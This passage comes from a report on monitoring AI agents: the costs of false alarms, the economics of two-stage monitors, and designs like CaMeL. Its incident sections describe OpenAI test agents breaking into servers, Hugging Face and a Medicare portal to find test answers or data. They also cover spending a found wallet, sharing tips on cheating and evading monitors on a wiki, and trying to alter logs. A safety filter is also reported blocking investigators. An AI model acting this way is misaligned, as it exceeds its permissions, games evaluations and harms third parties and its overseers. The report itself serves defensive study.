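| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 9,999 of the company's 10,000 sessions.

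### How common attacks on agents are

One attack in 10,000 sessions is an assumption, and there is little published evidence on the real rate. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of prompt injections planted in material that agents read rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of all the prompts it observed.

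These are detections, not confirmed attacks. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag that share of prompts even if there were no attacks at all. If d is the share of prompts that a detector flags, the true base rate is

b = (d − f) / (r − f)

If the detector flags 1 percent of prompts (d) and catches 83 percent of attacks (r), a false-positive rate (f) of 0.4 percent implies that 0.7 percent of prompts contain an attack, while a rate of 0.9 percent implies only 0.1 percent. A difference of half a percentage point in f therefore changes the estimate about sixfold. False alarms are less likely to explain the fivefold rise, unless Check Point changed its detector or started monitoring different customers.

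Most attempts also fail. In the Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks. If 1 percent of prompts contained an injection and the same share succeeded, there would be about nine successful attacks per million prompts. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers may be less skilled than the testers or know more about their target.

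Records of older kinds of attack also suggest that successful attacks are rare. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility with more than 17,000 users in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). Its staff recorded 11 successful attacks in a little over four years, or about one every four to five months. If an organisation had a similar record for its agents, one attack a day would be far too high an estimate, and its monitor's precision would be much lower than 2 percent.

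The base rate also depends on the kind of harm. Li and colleagues say that leaks of credentials and other data were relatively common at Uber, while other kinds of attack were "exceedingly rare". A company could therefore have good reason to trust its monitor's alerts about leaked keys but doubt its alerts about malicious instructions, even if r and f were the same for both.

### From test results to daily alerts

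A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out frequent false alarms at this scale. A tool that wrongly flags 1.15 percent of harmless tasks would still have a 5 percent chance of matching Uber's perfect score on 260 of them (0.9885^260 ≈ 0.05), and it would raise about 115 false alarms a day.

A company would need about 36,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that f is below one in 12,000. The fleet produces that many in four days, so a company can quickly measure its false-positive rate on its own traffic if someone checks the alerts. Measuring recall takes much longer. At one attack a day, the fleet would need six weeks to produce 42 attacks, the number in Uber's benchmark, and the company would have to know about all of them.

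A rate per tool call also differs from a rate per session. If a monitor checks all 28.5 tool calls of an average task in Uber's benchmark and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a session is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^28.5 ≈ 11 percent

A rate that seemed to produce 40 false alarms a day would then produce them in nearly 1,100 sessions. If only the first stage ran, its 8.5 percent rate would cause a false alarm in 92 percent of sessions.

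Data from actual use is consistent with the 11 percent. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that at the payroll software company Gusto, roughly 10 percent of session transcripts since mid-May included an action that auto mode had blocked. The close match is partly luck, because Gusto's figure includes correct blocks and its sessions may be longer or shorter than Uber's tasks. Auto mode also lets many calls through unchecked, such as file reads and edits inside the project. If it checked only half of the 28.5 calls, the expected share would be about 6 percent.

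Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A classifier that misclassifies one company's deployment command will probably block it every time. The false alarms would then fall in fewer sessions, with several in each.

Gusto's count doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so the 10 percent figure doesn't establish either part of the conclusion Vorwerck draws from it, that the classifier "is doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks". One Gusto engineer did say that when the classifier stopped a session, the reason made sense.

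### How people respond to false alarms

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) explained why mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little. Software that reads scanned pages can correct many errors by checking which words make sense together. A spam filter can let doubtful messages through, because an unwanted email in the inbox does little harm. In intrusion detection, by contrast, a false alarm takes up an expert's time, and a missed attack can put a whole network at risk.

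Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. One participant said that one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was an actual threat, while another said 50 in 200. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99 percent of the alarms were false "but we still have to look at them".

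The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two different problems. In a strict false alarm, the tool was wrong about what happened. In a "benign trigger", the tool correctly found what it was designed to detect, such as an old version of Java, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for keeping it. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem.

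The samples were small, and two-thirds of the interviewees worked in the UK, so the exact proportions mean little. The distinction between false alarms in the strict sense and benign triggers is still useful for monitoring agents. A better language model could reduce strict false alarms. One interviewee described a customer who sold "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding table. Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A language model would easily tell the furniture from the command. The alerts about Uber's own security testers, by contrast, were benign triggers.

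Yang and colleagues measured the same problem in the supercomputing facility's network alerts. The facility's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020 onwards. Benign activity triggered about 49 percent of the alerts, and failed attacks triggered at least 27 percent. Only 0.01 percent were related to a successful attack. There were even fewer successful attacks than that share suggests, because one break-in through a misconfigured database set off about 1,100 alerts.

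Despite this volume, the network alerts did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks. More alerts about activity a tool can already detect don't help it find activity it can't record. The facility deliberately leaves part of its network open to outside researchers, which attracts more failed attacks than an ordinary company would face.

Financial firms have long searched language for misconduct. In 2007, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, issued guidance on how firms should review staff emails, covering keyword searches, random samples and combinations of the two. A search for "guarantee" would find a broker who promises a client a guaranteed return, but also every disclaimer that returns are not guaranteed. Random samples can find misconduct that uses none of the keywords. OpenAI samples 5 percent of agent sessions for the same reason.

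Analysts misjudge some alerts even when they give them their attention. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre reviewed real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83 percent of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. An analyst who can't explain why an alarm is false will struggle to write a rule that prevents similar ones.

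False alarms gradually reduce this attention. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In 2013, thieves stole card data from the US retailer Target after its security staff ignored a genuine alarm from a new malware detector. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that the detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that feature off. They say such caution is common, because security teams don't want a tool that is often wrong to disrupt the business.

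Developers who supervise coding agents react similarly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run an action but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits. Most of the actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable in itself. But 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all checks off. Too many interruptions can lead people to turn the monitor off, which reduces its recall to zero.

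An attacker can exploit this reaction. Before planting an instruction in a ticket, they could fill the ticket system with harmless text that resembles an attack. After a week of false alarms, analysts would be more likely to dismiss the real one.

### What a false alarm costs, and when a second stage pays

These costs fit into a simple model. Let m be the cost of the model's review per session, a the cost of an analyst's time per alert, w the cost of interrupted work per alert, and L the loss from an attack that nobody stops. Let q be the probability that an analyst recognises a real attack when the monitor flags one. The average cost per session is then

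m + (b × r + (1 − b) × f) × (a + w) + b × (1 − r × q) × L

Suppose that an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alert at $80 an hour, so that a is $20, and that a successful attack costs $10,000. These are illustrative figures. For the model's review, Uber's cost of 2.4 cents per task is a reasonable estimate. If analysts recognise every real attack (q = 1) and alerts interrupt nobody's work (w = 0), the daily costs for 10,000 sessions and one attack are:

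| | Model review | Analysts' time | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| First stage only (f = 8.5%, r = 93.4%) | $240 | $17,000 | $660 | $17,900 |
| Both stages (f = 0.4%, r = 83%) | $240 | $820 | $1,700 | $2,760 |

The monitor with the highest recall costs more than having no monitor. Its 850 alerts would take about 27 analysts a full working day, while the 41 alerts from both stages would take one analyst about ten hours.

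A second stage saves money when the false alarms it removes would have cost more than running it and missing the extra attacks it lets through. In this example, it removes 810 false alarms a day, worth $16,200 in analysts' time, and misses an additional 10.4 percent of attacks, so it saves money as long as a missed attack costs less than about $156,000. A company whose agents can access its customers' bank accounts might reasonably hire the 27 analysts instead.

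That calculation assumes that analysts are equally likely to spot the one real attack among 850 alerts and among 41. If they do better with the shorter list, the second stage can increase the number of attacks that people stop, even though it discards some real ones. This happens when analysts become at least 13 percent more likely to recognise an attack, for example if q rises from 50 to 57 percent. That improvement seems easy to achieve. In Anthropic's study of professional testers, the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell by more than two-thirds over a long session. With an effect of that size, the second stage would be worthwhile however much a missed attack costs.

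The result changes when software handles the false alarm. In auto mode, the agent tries another way, so Anthropic says a false positive "costs a single retry". Suppose a retry uses 5 cents of computing and the second stage costs 3 cents for each session it reviews. Removing 810 false alarms a day would then save about $40, but the second stage would cost $26. The second stage would save money overall only if a missed attack cost less than about $140. By this reasoning, a company should skip the second stage and let the first one block on its own.

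This argument is flawed because retries accumulate within a session. At 8.5 percent per call, an average session of 28.5 calls would contain two or three false blocks. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks a person for help, or ends the run if no one is available to ask. If errors were independent, about 150 of the 10,000 daily sessions would reach three in a row by chance, compared with almost none at 0.4 percent. Both numbers would probably be higher in practice, because an agent that retries a blocked task is likely to attempt something similar.

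Such a stop can be expensive. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. A false alarm that ended this run at 10:15 would have lost the engineer a night's work. If an engineer had to do even one hour of that work by hand, at the same $80 an hour, that would cost 1,600 times as much as a retry.

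An automatic retry also carries a security risk, because nobody investigates why the action was blocked. This hardly matters when an agent has merely overstepped. But if a sentence planted in a ticket caused the blocked action, the ticket stays there for the next agent to read. A company can limit this risk by letting the agent retry after every block while still sending analysts a few alerts, such as those involving credentials or several agents that read the same document.

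### What the first stage saves

Two-stage monitors are also meant to save compute. If a full review uses C units of compute, and a first stage uses c units on every session and passes a share p of sessions on to full review, two stages use less compute than reviewing everything in full when c is below (1 − p) × C. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 1 percent of sessions saves nearly 99 percent of the compute. Auto mode saves more because its second stage reads the same text as the first apart from the final instruction, so the provider can reuse most of the earlier computation.

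Uber's first stage is a full language model that sends 59 percent of tasks on to a full investigation, so it saves much less. Li and colleagues report that the tasks it settled cost 1.7 cents and took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 cents and 29.7 seconds for those it sent on. At 10,000 sessions a day, dropping the first stage would add only about $70 a day to model costs.

The false alarms would matter more. Without the first stage, Uber's system flagged two of the 260 harmless tasks, equivalent to 77 false alarms a day. At $20 each, they would cost about $1,540. Removing the stage would also raise recall by about 14 percentage points, so at one attack a day, it would pay if a missed attack costs more than about $12,000. This estimate is very uncertain, because two false alarms in 260 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 2.8 percent.

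A company could also have a model investigate alerts instead of an analyst, which would cut the cost of each investigation from $20 to a few cents. The model's conclusions would then need checking. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, built a test for models that do this work and found that they commonly declare a file safe or malicious without having looked it up. The test gives such answers at most 6 points out of 10, even when they are plausible. If a model clears alerts this way, the analysts' workload and recall both fall, but the company would notice only the smaller workload.

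### The effect of falling model prices

Language models are getting cheaper quickly, but estimates of the rate vary. The research group Epoch AI first found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates 13-fold a year.

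If the cost of model use fell 13-fold in a year, the $240 a day for reviewing the fleet would drop to about $18. With a 5-fold fall, it would drop to $48. The $820 for analysts' time would stay the same, since it depends on the number of alerts and on wages. Analysts' time in the example already costs more than three times as much as model use, and after a 13-fold fall it would cost about 45 times as much.

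Cheaper models therefore weaken the financial case for skipping a full review of any session. A company could spend the savings on lowering f, for example by having the model read the source code of tools, check the list of approved security tests or examine a month of related sessions. Removing source code access from Uber's system reduced recall and appears to have added false alarms, so this kind of spending can improve both.

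Lower prices also lead companies to run more agents, which works against these gains. If sessions grow tenfold while attacks stay at one a day, the base rate falls to a tenth of what it was, and f must fall by the same factor to keep precision the same. Axelsson expected this in 2000, reasoning that faster computers would produce more records to search without a matching rise in intrusions. But attackers can use cheap models too, and if the increase Check Point reported continues, there will be more attacks and a larger share of alerts will be real.

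## Incidents: which tools raised the alarm, and when

Timelines of real incidents show how long an alarm took to arrive and how people responded, which a monitor's error rates can't show. The most detailed ones date from the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into outside systems during tests and research. Their tasks were legitimate and no outside attacker directed them, but they overstepped, like the agent that borrows an SSH key to write a more thorough summary.

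### Two early alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

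The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and some left notes for each other on the Artifactory server. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those they discussed there.

Agents had started leaving such notes in May, during earlier training runs. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board.

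On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services are reachable. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't have to stop.

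The tool had raised a correct alert within about a day, without interpreting any text. OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's decision. Port sweeps are ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked harmless. But Artifactory was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not a target in the test. To read the alert correctly, the staff had to consider how far the agents' permission extended. Claude Code's auto mode also made mistakes most often on that question.

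The next alarm was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. By then, agents had held administrator access for nearly nine days. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it without the login that all the agents had shared, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes the June alert among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

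### Eleven days until the next alarm

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset they had uploaded caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its configuration, including login credentials. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing programs and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the attack with the evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated.

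OpenAI's timeline lists no alert about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken in until a week later. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

No alert came until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the monitoring tool detected unusual requests by Artifactory's accounts to the service that manages identities and permissions. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

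Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That is a short delay for a human security team, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of a host machine. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them solved the challenge it had been working on.

OpenAI linked its investigation to Hugging Face's on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Comparing strings of characters, without interpreting language, was therefore enough to show that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

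### Whether a monitor that reads reasoning would have been faster

OpenAI already used a language model to review its agents' reasoning, but it mainly monitored employees' coding agents, not research runs like these. OpenAI says in its technical report that the broader monitoring it introduced afterwards would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

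This is plausible because more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak from Hugging Face's servers, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI found that when its models tried to trick the programs that graded their work, their reasoning was "highly explicit" about it. Some tried to erase or alter their own records, but the attempts OpenAI observed didn't change the logs its monitors read.

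But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. It also gives no false-positive rate. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their investigation, but they didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so their work doesn't verify the claim.

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have changed the outcome in June as much as a better monitor would have.

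OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the incident. One safeguard, a set of classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks, would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This is weak evidence because the whole test consists of hacking, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that attacked only its assigned target.

The other, more relevant safeguard is the automatic reviewer in the coding agent Codex, which checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded session that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the agents' authorised actions the reviewer would have blocked, so it's unclear whether it can distinguish permitted hacking from unpermitted hacking.

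### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, although it had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model reviews the company's security records to separate real signals from everyday noise. Several such signals together revealed the break-in.

The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's later, longer report. Hugging Face therefore stopped the attack less than two and a half days after the first leak from its servers.

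noze gives a less flattering account of the detection. Several tools produced signals during the attack, including the SIEM, but nobody combined them in time or gave them a high enough priority. The two accounts are compatible if the signals came together only near the end. Most of the break-in also took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that the weekend cost it some time.

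The staff had to piece together about 17,600 actions. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that they had to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems". The agents also sent their commands through ordinary public services, such as text-sharing sites, so a rule that flags addresses with a bad reputation would have found little.

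Elastic says its endpoint and SIEM rules already look for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, such as stealing credentials and moving between machines. Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack after the details were public. But noze's account supports Elastic's basic point, because Hugging Face's existing tools did react. Those tools could not show that many weak signals belonged to one serious attack. A language model could help with that without reading any instruction to an agent.

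Hugging Face could recognise the attack without knowing its purpose, because a dataset that makes a server reveal its passwords has no innocent explanation. It learned the purpose only later. In its announcement on 16 July, Hugging Face described an attacker using an unidentified language model and said it had reported the case to law enforcement. OpenAI had the records showing that the agents wanted the data to cheat on a test.

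### When guardrails blocked the investigators

Language models also helped Hugging Face after the attack, although the first ones it tried did not. To reconstruct what had happened, its staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands to a model. Commercial providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, which is another case of the authorisation problem. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. These false alarms delayed the investigation when the company most needed to work quickly.

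The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose files anyone can download, and ran it on their own servers. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days and decode the agents' traffic. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The agents had compressed and scrambled the rest, so no keyword or pattern would have matched them until someone worked out the key.

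### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to study public spending on medicines. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent tried various techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and by September investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal data.

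Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
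| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has the weakness | 88 |

A monitor that read only the researchers' request would have found nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the agent's later actions. The agent failed at one institution, turned to another and found a way to make the server run commands sent through its public reporting page. A monitor that compared each step with the request could have flagged the last one, since research on spending doesn't require running commands on someone else's server.

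OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many to read by hand. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes searching the reasoning and actions in millions of past sessions, so a language model probably found the Medicare breach too. If so, the model could recognise the breach, and the 54-day delay occurred because nobody had used it to search those records earlier.

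Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but its staff learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI had sent to an address meant for tips from the public. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the email. More than a third of the total delay therefore came after the detection, and a better monitor would not have shortened that part.

### The hospital data and the cryptocurrency wallet

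*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October, and that it discovered or disclosed most of them months after they happened. Two of the cases include unusually clear evidence of what the agents were considering.

In one incident, a model researching hospital beds downloaded 24 years of data from a government website without permission, after bypassing the site's access controls. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. A second AI model graded the research but didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and it marked some of the responses correct.

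A language model was already assessing the agent's work but didn't reliably raise an alarm. Its job was to grade the research results, not to check whether the agent had obtained them by permitted means. In an essay that Forlini quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that when a grader overlooks a break-in, training rewards the agent for cheating, which can make another break-in more likely.

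In the other case, an agent paid for something on 26 June with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. The agent had considered whether this was allowed and decided that it was, reasoning that anyone could have found the wallet online and that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later.

A monitor has to follow reasoning like this through to the action. The agent names the permission it lacks, but a careful agent asks the same question and then stops, so an alert on every mention of ethics or permission would flag both. The wallet case would be fairly easy for a monitor that also checked the action, since the agent spent a stranger's money.

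### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly inactive German wiki about programming, for about two months to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The wiki's moderators noticed the pages and began deleting them in June. One agent then posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

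Editing a public wiki is permitted, so a log of connections and edits would show nothing obviously wrong except the volume. The harm was in the text, which anyone could read. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so a search for the company's name could have found those accounts without a language model.

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* credits the discovery to two outside researchers who found the edits by searching the internet. The headline is somewhat overstated, because the article also says OpenAI already knew about the activity. How OpenAI found out is unclear, so the case can't show whether its monitoring failed. The moderators reacted to the pages long before the public learned who had written them.

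How OpenAI classified each event mattered as much as its discovery. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. According to SiliconANGLE, it regarded the wiki edits as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research, and it didn't announce them.

### What case reports leave out

Published cases can't be used to calculate recall, the share of attacks that monitoring detects, however many cases are collected. An attack that nobody detected never becomes a case, and an attack that a monitor stopped at once rarely does.

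The true average delay is probably also longer than the published cases suggest, because the list leaves out incidents that hadn't been found yet. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, and the company found many of them in August or September. An incident from September that took three months to find wouldn't have appeared in a list published in October. The scarcity of recent cases might mean that OpenAI's newer safeguards work, or only that its reviewers haven't found the later incidents yet.

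Companies also choose what to publish. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial, but the 19 cases OpenAI selected are a tiny fraction of the total. SiliconANGLE notes that the industry has no standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training and testing.

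The timing of disclosure even affects which incident counts as the first. CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026) covers a Melbourne man who asked his OpenClaw agent to book a place in a popular gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the booking system. When ABC News reported this in August, researchers called it Australia's first documented autonomous cyberattack. The Medicare breach had happened in June, but the government didn't disclose it until late September.

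OpenAI features prominently in these cases partly because it has published so many of them. That doesn't mean other companies' agents behave better or their monitors work faster. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 further actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests where models tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded.

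The cases with good timelines also don't include an attacker who wrote a harmful instruction, although such attacks have happened. In August 2025, malware in the compromised software package Nx gave written instructions to AI tools on developers' machines. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that people had run largely through Claude by presenting harmful work as legitimate testing. Researchers also discovered two weaknesses, EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, that let attackers extract data from an assistant by planting text. They found these by looking for flaws, so the discoveries don't show how soon a monitor would have detected a real attack.

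### What caught each case

Tools that examined events raised the quickest alarms, in cases where agents scanned networks, stole credentials or took over accounts. People then lost time deciding what the alarms meant. When the individual steps looked more like ordinary web use, discovery usually took months and depended on someone reading the text of old sessions or pages.

| Case | What the agents were doing | What caught it | Time from the harm to the discovery |
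|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's Artifactory server | A hacking test | A port-sweep alert, which staff set aside, and then an outage | About 1 day, then nearly 9 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | The same kind of test | A language model reviewing security events | Less than 2.5 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | The same kind of test | An alert about a different attack, then matching credentials | About 9 days |
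| Medicare portal | Research on medicine spending | A review of past sessions | Up to 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | A test task | OpenAI, by a method it hasn't described | At least 67 days |
| German wiki | Exchanging tips on cheating and evading monitors | The wiki's moderators, and later outside researchers | Weeks for the moderators, more than 3 months for the public |

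## Whether oversight of agents has to rely on language models

Tools that examine events raised several of the alarms in OpenAI's incidents, but people then had to work out whether the agents had permission for what they were doing. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day can't leave every such judgement to people. One view is that only a language model can make these judgements in their place, because only a model can compare an action with what a person asked for. Another is that a company can prevent harm by restricting what agents can do, whatever anyone asks of them. Some security teams rely instead on statistics about how agents normally behave.

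### Comparing an action with a request

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers typically use one advanced agent to monitor another. The best argument for doing so is that the user's request exists only in language. When a user in Ji and colleagues' test asked an agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", nobody could have written a rule for that request in advance, because which job the agent may cancel depends on what "my" and "stale" refer to that day.

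Rules based on types of action fail when an attack needs the same type of action as the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes a system of limits on agents' actions, lists 14 such cases. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent makes one payment whether or not an attacker has changed the account number on the bill.

Requests to an agent don't have to be in natural language. A user who wants a stale job cancelled could tick it in a list, and ordinary access-control software could then stop the agent from cancelling any other job. But people use agents to avoid this kind of work, and someone who has to tick 40 files might as well delete them without an agent. The argument for using a language model for oversight is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the permitted actions beforehand.

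### Limits that apply to every request

The simplest alternative is to give an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises tickets could run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that contains no SSH keys, with an allowlist of the only addresses it may contact. It then couldn't read the keys or send data to an unlisted address, whether prompted by the planted sentence in the ticket, the disgruntled employee's request or its own attempt to be thorough.

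A sandbox can let a developer's agent register a new SSH key with a code-hosting service while protecting the private key from theft. An SSH key has a public half and a private half, and the service needs only the public one, so the sandbox can include the public file and leave out the private one.

These limits work less well for agents with broad jobs. A coding agent may need production passwords one day and access to an unfamiliar website the next. Agents can also escape sandboxes, as OpenAI found when its test agents reached the internet through the server that supplied their software packages. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories tightened their restrictions after the summer's incidents while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. After its test agents took action against real people, AISI both tightened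 their internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL lets an agent handle hostile text without letting that text choose its actions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the ticket case, the steps are these:

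1. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program: fetch the ticket, have it summarised, return the summary.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores the text in a variable, which the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary. The interpreter stores that too.
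4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model. It might spoil the summary, but the program has no step that opens an SSH key, and nothing in the ticket can add one.

Even with the models divided, an attacker can tamper with the data. Suppose the program looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. An attacker who posts a false address there receives the message, even though the program follows the steps the user wanted. The tags are meant to prevent this by letting a policy block the program from sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source.

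An attacker can also influence which part of a program runs. If the program alerts an engineer whenever a ticket is urgent, anyone who can write a ticket can trigger the alert. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because the user's request already included both outcomes.

CaMeL still uses a language model to interpret what the user wants. Unlike a monitor, the model does this before any hostile text arrives, and ordinary code then restricts the agent to that interpretation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore classes CaMeL as a change to how an agent is built rather than a form of monitoring.

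### How FIDES tracks untrusted text

A program written in advance can't adapt to what the agent finds. Microsoft's FIDES therefore keeps the usual agent loop but controls what the model reads (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

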